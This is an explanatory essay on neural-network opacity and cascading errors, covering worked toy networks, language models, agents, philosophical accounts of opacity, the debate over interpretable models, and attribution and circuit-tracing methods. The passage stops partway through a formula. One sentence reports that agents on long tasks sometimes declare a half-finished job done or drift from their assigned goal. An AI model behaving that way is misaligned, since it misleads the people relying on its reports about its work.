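# Opacity and cascading error in machine learning systems

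## Neural networks, pipelines and agents: the basics

Machine learning programs acquire their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Chatbots, speech recognisers and machine translators mostly run on neural networks, which are numerical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Opacity means that an expert who inspects such a network cannot say why it gives an output, or how training produced its numbers. In a cascade, one error causes further errors in later steps or other components, so a small mistake can end as a large failure. Understanding either subject requires knowing roughly what a network computes and how engineers join networks into larger systems.

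### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and one more number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a set of units that work side by side on the same inputs, and a hidden layer is one between the network's input and output.

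A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output can already do something that a single weighted sum cannot. Its task here is "exclusive or": the output should be 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. These weights do it:

$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$

$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$

$y = h_1 - 2h_2$

With both inputs at 1, the hidden units give 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. All four cases come out right:

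| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The ReLU matters in the top row, where the sum inside $h_2$ is −1 and the ReLU turns it into 0. Without it, the whole network would reduce to $y = 2 - x_1 - x_2$, which gives 2 when both inputs are 0. Other weights would not help, because stacked weighted sums with nothing nonlinear between them always reduce to one weighted sum. If that sum gives 0 when both inputs are 0 and 1 when either input alone is 1, it must give 2 when both are 1.

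The weights and biases are the network's parameters. This network has nine, counting an output bias of zero. The numbers its units produce for a given input are called activations. A layer's activations form a vector, which here is (2, 1) when both inputs are on. Parameters normally stay fixed while people use a network, but activations are computed anew for each input. With only nine parameters, a person can read off what each unit does: $h_1$ counts the inputs that are on, $h_2$ responds only when both are on, and the output unit uses $h_2$ to cancel that case. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

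Nobody chooses those values one by one. Training sets them, by running the network on examples, measuring how wrong each output is, and moving every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the weight on $h_2$ were −1 instead of −2. For two ones the network would then give 1 where the right answer is 0. If half the squared error is the measure of wrongness, its slope with respect to an output weight is the error times the activation which that weight multiplies: 1 × 2 for the weight on $h_1$, and 1 × 1 for the weight on $h_2$. A step of one tenth against the slope moves the two weights from 1 and −1 to 0.8 and −1.1, and the output falls from 1 to 0.5. (Real training would adjust the other seven parameters in the same step.)

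The step also makes the network less accurate for the inputs 1 and 0, where its output changes from exactly 1 to 0.8. So training has to go over many examples many times, and each parameter ends up as a compromise among the examples. In a network with many layers, an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes in one sweep from the output back towards the input.

### How a language model writes

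A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. English tokens are mostly whole words. German tokens are often shorter, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 in a twelve-word German title by Einstein. Given "So long and thanks for", their example model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". A program then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end.

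The random draw means that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. More importantly, the model's output becomes its input. Once "all" is added to the text, the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77. The basic loop never removes a token. The model can later correct something false it has written, but the false words stay in the text it uses to predict everything after them.

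Most large language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of about a dozen to about a hundred blocks. The vector at each token's position is called its residual stream. Every component in a block reads the current vector and adds its result to it. In the standard design, components can communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out in a formal proposition.

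Attention is the operation that carries information between positions. For each token, it computes a weighted sum of vectors derived from that token and the ones before it, giving the most weight to those that match best. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". Here the vector for "it" draws most heavily on "chicken" and "road", since the pronoun could still refer to either.

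Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. Jurafsky and Martin list three further stages. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses labeled with the one that a person or another model preferred, and finally on problems with checkable answers, where a correct response receives a numerical reward. All four stages adjust the same parameters.

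The last stage is especially useful for teaching models to write out intermediate steps before an answer, called "reasoning" text or a chain of thought. In one sample problem in the textbook, Herman feeds birds half a cup of seed every morning and every afternoon through December, January and February. The worked solution adds 31, 31 and 28 to get 90 days, adds two halves to get one cup a day, and multiplies to get 90 cups. A model produces such lines in the same loop as any other text, and they become part of the input for the answer, which lets the model carry an intermediate result forward as text. The loop does not guarantee that these lines also describe the computation that produced the answer.

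### Pipelines and agents

Few products consist of one network running once. A pipeline is a chain of components in which each takes the previous one's output as its input. The designer fixes the order in advance. A phone app for spoken translation, for example, can use a speech recogniser to turn a sentence into text, a translation model to turn the text into another language, and a synthesiser to read the result aloud. The translation model receives only the text, so an odd word can't be checked against the recording at that stage.

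An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, and receives the results. This is a small technical change from a chatbot, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as adding a set of actions to what the model can generate. Ordinary software around the model carries out the actions and adds the results to the model's input. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, calls this software the harness and reports that the same model completes longer tasks with a better harness.

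One run in the textbook, taken from a 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues, starts with a trivia question: apart from the Apple Remote, what can control the program the remote was originally designed for? The model writes that it should look up the Apple Remote, then searches for it. The result mentions a media program, Front Row. A search for "Front Row" finds no page with that title but returns a list of similar ones, including "Front Row (software)". The model searches for that title, finds that Front Row is a discontinued media program, and answers that the keyboard's function keys can control it.

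A trajectory is the recorded sequence of thoughts, actions and observations in one run. This one contains four thoughts, three observations and four actions, the last of which delivers the answer. The agent chose its steps as it went, rather than following an order set by a designer. It searched for Front Row because of what the Apple Remote page contained, and it tried the longer title because the shorter one had failed. At every turn, the model received the whole history as text, so an error in an early observation would have been present for every later decision. In practice, systems mix pipelines and agents, and a component of a pipeline may itself be an agent.

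### Local errors and failures

Suppose a doctor uses the translation app to tell a patient to take fifteen drops, and the recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty". The translation model translates "fifty drops" correctly, the synthesiser pronounces it clearly, and the patient takes more than three times the intended dose. The recogniser has made a local error, which is a wrong result at one step or component, judged on the input that step received. The other two components have made no local errors. The overdose is a failure, which is a wrong or harmful result of the whole system.

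The same distinction applies within a single piece of reasoning text. If a model gives February 29 days in Herman's problem, it gets a total of 91 days and then 91 cups. The multiplication is correct given 91 days. A reader who judges each line on its own input would count one mistake and find the line that needs fixing, whereas marking each line against the true solution would produce two or three mistakes without showing which one caused the others.

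Local errors and failures can also occur without each other. If the agent in the Apple Remote run had copied down the wrong release date for the device, its answer would have been the same, because nothing later depended on the date. An agent can also search sensibly, read the page correctly and still give a wrong answer because the page was out of date. A step that achieves nothing is not necessarily an error either. The search for "Front Row" found no page, but it was reasonable given what the agent had read by then.

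The distinction is not always this clear. A human interpreter who heard "fifty drops" might find the dose strange and ask the doctor to repeat it. Whether a translation model makes a local error by not asking depends on what its designers meant it to do, so counting local errors requires first deciding what each component is responsible for. Some failures in long runs are even harder to attribute to a single step. Chen and colleagues mention agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift away from the goal they were given. Tests of single steps do not reveal these problems, and drift in particular may have no identifiable starting point.

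Opacity and cascading error belong in one account because an error that nobody can trace is hard to stop. If the patient's family knows only that the app's output was "fifty", they cannot tell whether the recogniser or the translation model made the error, and an engineer who improves the wrong one will see the failure again. The text that passes between the app's components is at least readable, but the intermediate results inside a network are activations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats the researcher Chris Olah's comparison of studying activations to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, whose instructions are all present but in a form meant for a machine.

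Longer runs are harder to trace. A model like Llama 3.1 405B uses each of its parameters about once per token, or roughly 400 billion multiplications, so a run of 50,000 tokens takes about 20 quadrillion. The operator could in principle save every product and still have no explanation of why the run went wrong. The trajectory is short enough for a person to read, but it records what the model wrote and what came back and omits the computation in between. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers and found that a single pass or fail verdict on the final result becomes less informative as tasks grow longer, and that researchers respond by judging the steps along the way. A single annotator sorted the papers, largely by keyword rules, so the pattern is better evidence of where researchers are focusing than of how errors behave.

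## What it means for a neural network to be opaque

An operator can save every multiplication of a run and still be unable to explain it. Philosophers have described this missing knowledge in several ways. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) gave an early and influential definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly those that bear on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

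On this definition, a network is opaque only relative to a particular person. The nine-parameter "exclusive or" network is opaque to someone until they work through its table. Llama 3.1 405B is opaque to everybody. Whether it is essentially opaque depends on what counts as relevant. If every multiplication counts, no human will ever know them all, but if a summary of what the layers do is enough, somebody might one day write it. Humphreys says that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process, and compares this to how one mathematician needs a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to state.

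Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three causes of opacity. A company may keep its algorithm secret, the people affected may lack the technical training to read it, or the system may be so large, and its calculations so unlike human reasoning, that even skilled people with full access can't follow it. Disclosure helps with secrecy and education helps with the lack of training, but neither does much to make the third kind of system understandable.

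Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity that can remain even for a skilled person with full access to a system. Functional opacity is not knowing what algorithm the system carries out. Climate models become opaque in this way when programmers add local fixes that have no basis in theory, until the program no longer follows any procedure they could write down. Structural opacity is not knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists who ran the same model in two standard software packages found coding errors that their field had not noticed. Run opacity is not knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, and reading the code would not reveal this.

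The program that runs a trained network can be short and clear, and anyone who has the weights can trace how each unit responds to an input, at least in a smaller network. Engineers also know the learning procedure, but they do not know what procedure the trained weights carry out. On Creel's scheme, the network therefore mainly lacks functional transparency.

Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. They lack the kind of explanation a doctor gives when justifying a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray. A network is training-opaque when experts cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data. In that case, they lack the kind of explanation a doctor gives by saying that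 the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

### Adding one property at a time

Writers have attributed the opacity of neural networks to at least five properties: the networks are big, they compute with continuous quantities instead of discrete symbols, they are nonlinear, their hidden units have no meaning assigned in advance, and they learn incrementally from small batches of data in a random order. Søgaard tests whether a property is enough to cause opacity by adding it to a model that everyone considers transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. The starting models are a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then questions, and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies together the evidence from each feature of the input.

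| Property added | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Parameters without set meaning | No | No |
| Incremental training | No | Yes, if the order of the data can change the result |

Continuity doesn't explain why neural networks are opaque, because Naive Bayes also works with probabilities, and a tree that tests whether someone is taller than a certain height is easy to read. Nonlinearity doesn't explain it either, because small trees are nonlinear and can be easy to follow. For example, one of Søgaard's trees outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes. This is "exclusive or" with the answers swapped, which no single weighted sum can compute. Parameters without set meaning also fail to explain opacity. A hidden unit that combines several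 inputs resembles mass, which is volume times density, and a tree that tests mass is no harder to read than one that tests volume.

A balanced decision tree with a million end points is only about 20 questions deep, since each question doubles the number of possible end points and $2^{20}$ is just over a million. For any one input, a person can read about 20 answers and state exactly why the tree gave its output. But the definition concerns why the tree predicts as it does in general, and nobody can keep a million rules in mind. In a lopsided tree, where each question settles one case and passes the rest along, even a single path could have hundreds of thousands of conditions.

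A large decision tree can be opaque as a whole even though many of its individual decisions are not. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) likewise notes that a large logical model can have a short explanation for each case. Creel warns against treating a few readable paths as representative of the whole model. How much of the tree someone needs to understand depends on their purpose. A rejected loan applicant may need only the twenty conditions that led to the decision, but an engineer who wants to predict where the tree will next go wrong needs much more.

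For Naive Bayes, take a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. It counts how often each word occurs in each kind of review and treats the words as independent:

$$\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid\text{words})}{P(\text{negative}\mid\text{words})}=\frac{P(\text{positive})}{P(\text{negative})}\times\prod_i\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{positive})}{P(w_i\mid\text{negative})}$$

If "superb" appears in 30 of 1,000 positive reviews and 3 of 1,000 negative ones, it multiplies the odds that a review is positive by 10. If "dull" appears in 10 positive and 40 negative ones, it divides those odds by 4. Starting from even odds, a review with both words comes out at 2.5 to 1 in favour of positive, and the reason is obvious. With a vocabulary of a million words and a very long review, thousands of factors may each shift the odds slightly either way. Søgaard argues that such a decision often has no short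 list of decisive words, so nobody can take in the reasons for it, and the classifier is inference-opaque. The method is still simple, and the classifier is not training-opaque, because each factor comes from two counts that anyone can redo.

Incremental training has the opposite effect. In the earlier training example, one step on the inputs 1 and 1 moved the first output weight of the "exclusive or" network from 1 to 0.8. If the next example is 1 and 0, the network outputs 0.8 instead of 1, and a second step moves the weight to 0.82. If the order is reversed, the network already gets 1 and 0 right, so that step changes nothing, and the weight ends at 0.8. The same data can therefore produce different weights depending on their order. After millions of steps in an unrecorded order, nobody can say how a parameter got its value, even in a network with only two parameters. Some incremental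 methods reach the same model whatever the order, and Søgaard exempts those.

One objection is that the test examines the properties one at a time, while real networks combine them. Søgaard replies that other learning methods are also large, incremental and full of parameters with no fixed meaning, and that he has found no small, inference-opaque model in the literature. He therefore hypothesizes that no small models are inference-opaque, though he says he has no proof that size is the only cause.

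I think the worry is stronger than that reply allows, because a network's effective size depends on the other properties. A linear network with two inputs, one output and a billion parameters can be multiplied out into a single weighted sum with three numbers, which is as transparent as a model can be.

A neural network is hard to survey because many parameters remain even after it is simplified as far as possible, and nonlinearity prevents further simplification.

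One possible counterexample comes from *AlgZoo*, a public collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026. One family of these networks learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The 10-parameter member handles lists of two, and the researchers calculated from its weights alone that it should err about once in 13,000 lists, very close to the rate they measured. They believe they more or less understand a 32-parameter member too.

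The researchers could not fully explain the 432-parameter network, which handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It reads the numbers one by one and updates 16 hidden units after each. One unit approximately stores the largest number before the latest, and another stores the amount by which the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum. The researchers identified the roles of five units, including these two, and a network they built by hand on the same idea reached 99% accuracy. Most of the other 11 units are more densely connected, and the researchers could not match them to anything in the hand-built network.

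Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on what counts as explaining why a network works. ARC sets a high standard. It requires estimating a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, at least as efficiently as by testing the network on random inputs. An expert could fail to meet that standard and still say something true and general about the network. But 432 parameters is very few, and a decision tree with 432 questions would not take a research team to understand. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of opacity unless it is combined with a measure of how much they interact.

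### Secrecy, randomness and unpredictability

People often call a system opaque because its owner keeps it secret. The standard example is COMPAS, a score that US courts have used in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Its formula is a trade secret, but experts designed it by hand, and according to Rudin its documentation suggests that people could follow the formula if the company published it. Llama 3.1 405B is opaque even though Meta has published its weights, because nobody can follow them. Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* criticises the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it.

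Opacity is also different from randomness. A program that flips a fair coin is random but can be fully understood. A language model that always picks its most likely token is as opaque as one that samples, even though it makes no random draws. If a program does make random draws, the operator can record them, which reduces run opacity but doesn't explain why the network assigned the probabilities it did.

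Opacity is different from unpredictability. Take the rule "halve the number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one". It is easy to apply, but few people would guess that 27 reaches 1 after 111 steps, and the natural way to find out is to apply the rule repeatedly. Creel allows for programs like this, whose output nobody can predict without completing the computation. Conversely, a person can predict that a strong chess program will beat them without knowing how it chooses its moves.

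### When anyone can read every weight

Søgaard takes seriously the objection that a neural network isn't opaque at all, since its weights can all be read. Everything that happens inside a network when it runs is explicit, and in theory a computer could print it all out, which isn't true of a human brain. He concludes that a network is inference-opaque only in the sense that its inference, though accessible, is too complex for a person to grasp in a reasonable time.

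At one multiplication per second, a person would need more than 12,000 years to check the calculation behind a single token from Llama 3.1 405B. Creel argues that any program can be traced step by step, but a sufficiently large one remains opaque to every actual human. The argument responds to an earlier proposal by Humphreys that a process would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough to examine each step.

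But a reader with unlimited patience might still not understand the network. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Its output would be "a mountain of computer tape", and nothing on the tape would be labelled as temperature or turbulence. To find those, a physicist needs concepts that apply to many molecules at once. Someone who had checked every multiplication in a network would likewise know that the arithmetic was right, and might have no idea which of the numbers mattered or what they jointly represented. (Networks can also store several features in the same units, which makes the numbers harder still to interpret.)

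The objection is therefore correct about access but wrong about understanding. It also shows why it helps to treat opacity as relative to a person, as Humphreys does. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers sometimes use the word for a property of an AI system and sometimes for the situation of the people who deal with it. If opacity describes the people's situation, better concepts and tools can make a network less opaque without changing its weights.

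### The case against opaque models in high-stakes decisions

Rudin argues that for decisions about bail, medical treatment and the like, developers should stop trying to explain black boxes and build models that people can read. Her term "black box" covers both functions too complicated to understand and functions that a company keeps secret. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who make or review a high-stakes decision need to check how a model arrived at its output, and to combine that output with facts the model did not have.
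2. A black box prevents them from doing this properly.
3. A second model that explains the black box does not solve the problem.
4. For most decisions of this kind, an interpretable model can be about as accurate.
5. So nobody should deploy a black box for such a decision where an equally good interpretable model exists.

COMPAS is an example of a score that needs to be combined with outside facts. It does not account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to consider that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If they could read the formula, they would see that it leaves out the seriousness of the crime.

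COMPAS also takes more than 130 inputs, which people type in. If 1% of entries contain a mistake and mistakes are independent, the chance that a form has at least one is $1-0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. For a model with three inputs, it would be about 3%. This is a good reason to prefer models with fewer inputs, but it is not really about opacity, since people would make just as many typing errors if the formula were published. Readers could then check the arithmetic, though, and see which errors mattered.

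Rudin points out that a second model used to explain the original must sometimes disagree with it, because otherwise the second model could replace the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and the user does not know which ones. Even when the two models' outputs agree closely, they may compute them differently.

Rudin's argument depends mostly on the claim that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones. Her best-known evidence is a model that the CORELS algorithm produced from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Its error rates on the Broward data are similar to those of COMPAS. In an earlier project on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms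 that Rudin and her colleagues tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. They gained more by reading the models to find mistakes in the data and then correcting them.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results elsewhere. Finite data usually allow many models that are almost equally accurate, and she calls this set of models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This conjecture supports searching for a simple model but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

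The evidence that interpretable models can match opaque ones is strong for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. It is weaker for images, where Rudin cites networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples and are nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. No interpretable model comes near a transformer at writing or translating text. Since the proposed rule applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists, it would not forbid an opaque language model. It would rule out many risk scores, and sellers would have to show that no simpler model does as well. Rudin's weaker alternative would only require them to report how accurate the interpretable methods were.

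### Whether reliability is enough

Other philosophers deny that people need to understand a model to be justified in using it. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never met this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong, so London gives more weight to careful trials and considers it a mistake to give up accuracy for an explanation.

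Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma developed a more general account in 2021, which they call computational reliabilism. On this account, a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result if the process behind it is reliable. Reliability can be established without following the process, through verification and validation of the software, tests of its robustness, its record of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts. They add that a doctor with good reason to believe a diagnosis may still lack sufficient reason to act on it, because ethical questions about the patient remain.

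In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve those goals. For example, an auditor needs only a risk score's outputs and a record of what happened to learn whether the score makes more mistakes about one racial group than another.

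Examining a system's outputs can measure its error rates but can't answer some other questions. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS using race among other factors, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Reading the formula would settle this immediately, but outputs from past cases can't easily do so, because a formula that uses race and one that uses factors correlated with race may give nearly the same scores.

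Whether an opaque network is acceptable also depends on the alternative. Søgaard imagines a doctor whose sleep apnea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows, and who now diagnoses another bushy-browed patient with the condition. Nobody, perhaps not even the doctor, can find out whether the eyebrows influenced the diagnosis, because people's reports of their own reasons are often unreliable. An opaque network with a good test record looks acceptable next to this doctor but not next to an equally accurate three-line rule, and nothing in London's argument favours the network over the rule. The two sides really disagree only where the opaque model is, or seems to be, more accurate than the transparent one.

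The value of a test record then becomes the central issue. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen cases, a statistician who knows nothing about its inner workings can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But this holds only if future cases come from the same population as the test cases. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. That shortcut would improve the network's test results at hospitals with the same practices, but its accuracy could fall sharply once the equipment changed.

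Defenders of reliability can answer that the tests were too narrow and that a good one would have varied the equipment. That is fair, but testers first have to think of varying the equipment, and knowing what a model responds to is one of the better ways to decide what to vary. Researchers used both methods on the errors in the cosmology software. They detected a problem by comparing the outputs of two programs, which required no understanding of either, and could then correct it in the code. The developers of a trained network have no equivalent lines of code to correct, and usually respond to a known fault by training the network further and testing it again.

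## Tracing a decision through a network

A developer who wants to correct a network's fault at its source needs a trace, an account of the steps from an input to an output. For the nine-parameter "exclusive or" network, one row of a table is enough, because each hidden unit has a role that a person can name. Researchers looking for such roles in larger networks were often puzzled to find units that appeared to have several unrelated ones. These units are called polysemantic. The best-known example is a unit in an image network that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

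### Three features in two units

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. A network represents more features than it has units, so a feature has to be a direction across several units instead of a unit of its own. Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features, A, B and C. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad C=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

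A later layer can read a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the products. An active feature then gives a reading of 1 on its own direction and $\cos 120^\circ=-0.5$ on each of the others. When several features are active, their vectors add up, and so do the readings.

| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
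|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only A is active, a ReLU turns both −0.5 readings into zero, and the result is exactly right. If A and B are active together, each reads as 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. The arrangement therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. Many features meet this condition. For example, a page about beekeeping rarely also discusses tax law.

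A single unit's value is not enough to identify which concepts are present. The first unit is −0.5 for both B and C, and a value of 0.5 could mean A at half strength or both A and B at full strength. Layers with thousands of units can have many more directions than units, all nearly at right angles to each other, so any two can interfere far less than in this example. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, used networks small enough for researchers to fully understand how units come to carry several concepts.

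Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for why units in InceptionV1, the image network behind much of the early evidence, were hard to interpret. Almost no unit in its last layer was easy to interpret, but nearly all became so after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Functions that look unrelated often developed from one another. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

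Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also find that short descriptions capture what units do, but Cammarata is a co-author, so this is not independent support. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single units to detect harmful text. The units generally did better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. If this line of work holds up, tracing will get easier, but a trace must also establish which units caused which others to become active, in addition to what each unit does.

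### Back to the input, the training data or the internal steps

Researchers use "attribution" for several different kinds of tracing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys them side by side. The small "exclusive or" network is enough to show how they differ.

Input attribution assigns each part of the input a share of the responsibility for the output. The gradient method uses the slope of the output with respect to each input. With both inputs at 1, each slope is 1 − 2 = −1, so raising either input slightly would lower the output. Shapley values, from game theory, switch the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and average the change each one makes. Here an input adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Both numbers are correct, but the gradient measures the effect of a small change, while the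 Shapley value measures the average effect of switching an input on from 0. A statement that an input "contributed −1" therefore means little unless it names the method. Neither number shows that $h_2$ exists.

Influence estimates trace an output to training examples by estimating how the output would differ if training had left out an example or given it more weight. Retraining a large model for each example would take far too much computation, so many methods estimate the effect from slopes instead. In the earlier illustration of training, one step on the inputs 1 and 1 lowered the network's output for the inputs 1 and 0 from 1 to 0.8, an influence of −0.2. The TracIn method adds up such effects over the course of training. Influence estimates address training-opacity, unlike the other methods in this section, which address inference-opacity.

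Activation patching traces an output to internal steps. A researcher copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures how the output changes. When both inputs are on, $h_2$ is 1 and the output is 0. Replacing $h_2$ with 0, its value when only one input is on, raises the output to 2, so $h_2$ was lowering the output. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researcher changed only $h_2$ and observed the result.

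Patching has two drawbacks in a large network. Every test needs a new run of the model, and finding that a component matters does not show what it represents. A polysemantic unit may matter because of any of the features it represents.

### Building a more readable copy

Attribution graphs are meant to overcome both drawbacks. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The method builds a copy of the model from more readable parts, then traces one output at a time through the copy.

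Each block of a transformer contains an attention component and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a layer of hidden units that works on one position at a time. The researchers train a second network, the cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. It has far more units than they do, but only a few are active on any token, and training encourages each one to stand for a single feature. The researchers simply call these units features. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

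$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the imitation of the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$. The encoder weights $W_{enc}$ determine what switches a feature on, and the decoder weights $W_{dec}$ determine what it adds. JumpReLU gives zero for any number below a threshold and leaves larger numbers unchanged. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

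$$L=\sum_{\ell}\left\|\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\right\|^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first part penalises inaccurate imitation, the second penalises active features, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Because tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1, a very active feature is penalised hardly more than a moderately active one, so the way to reduce the penalty is to leave features off. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

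Training a transcoder takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 5 million features, for a model with 9 billion parameters, would take 3,844 hours (about 160 days) on a single H100, a chip made for AI work. Researchers do this once per model and can then trace as many prompts as they like.

The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the 18-layer model's MLPs. The two models' most likely next tokens matched in 50% of cases. The gap is large, even though the researchers excluded the easiest tokens by choosing prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Reconstruction errors can compound across layers because earlier errors distort the residual stream that later layers use.

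### Tracing an acronym

The 18-layer model completes the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Half the time, the replacement model would not be accurate enough to explain such a completion, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They run the original model, measure the difference between each true MLP output and its imitation, and add that difference back as an error node. The corrected copy, called the local replacement model, then produces exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. Because the correction guarantees this match, the match is not evidence that the copy reaches "DAG" in the same way as the original.

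The researchers also record the attention weights from the original run and hold them constant, although these weights normally depend on the text. They do the same for the numbers by which the model rescales its vectors. The only nonlinearity left is the JumpReLU inside each feature, so everything that passes between two features is a sum of products.

The attribution graph is a map of those sums. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

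$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{T}J_{\ell\to t}\;W_{enc,t}$$

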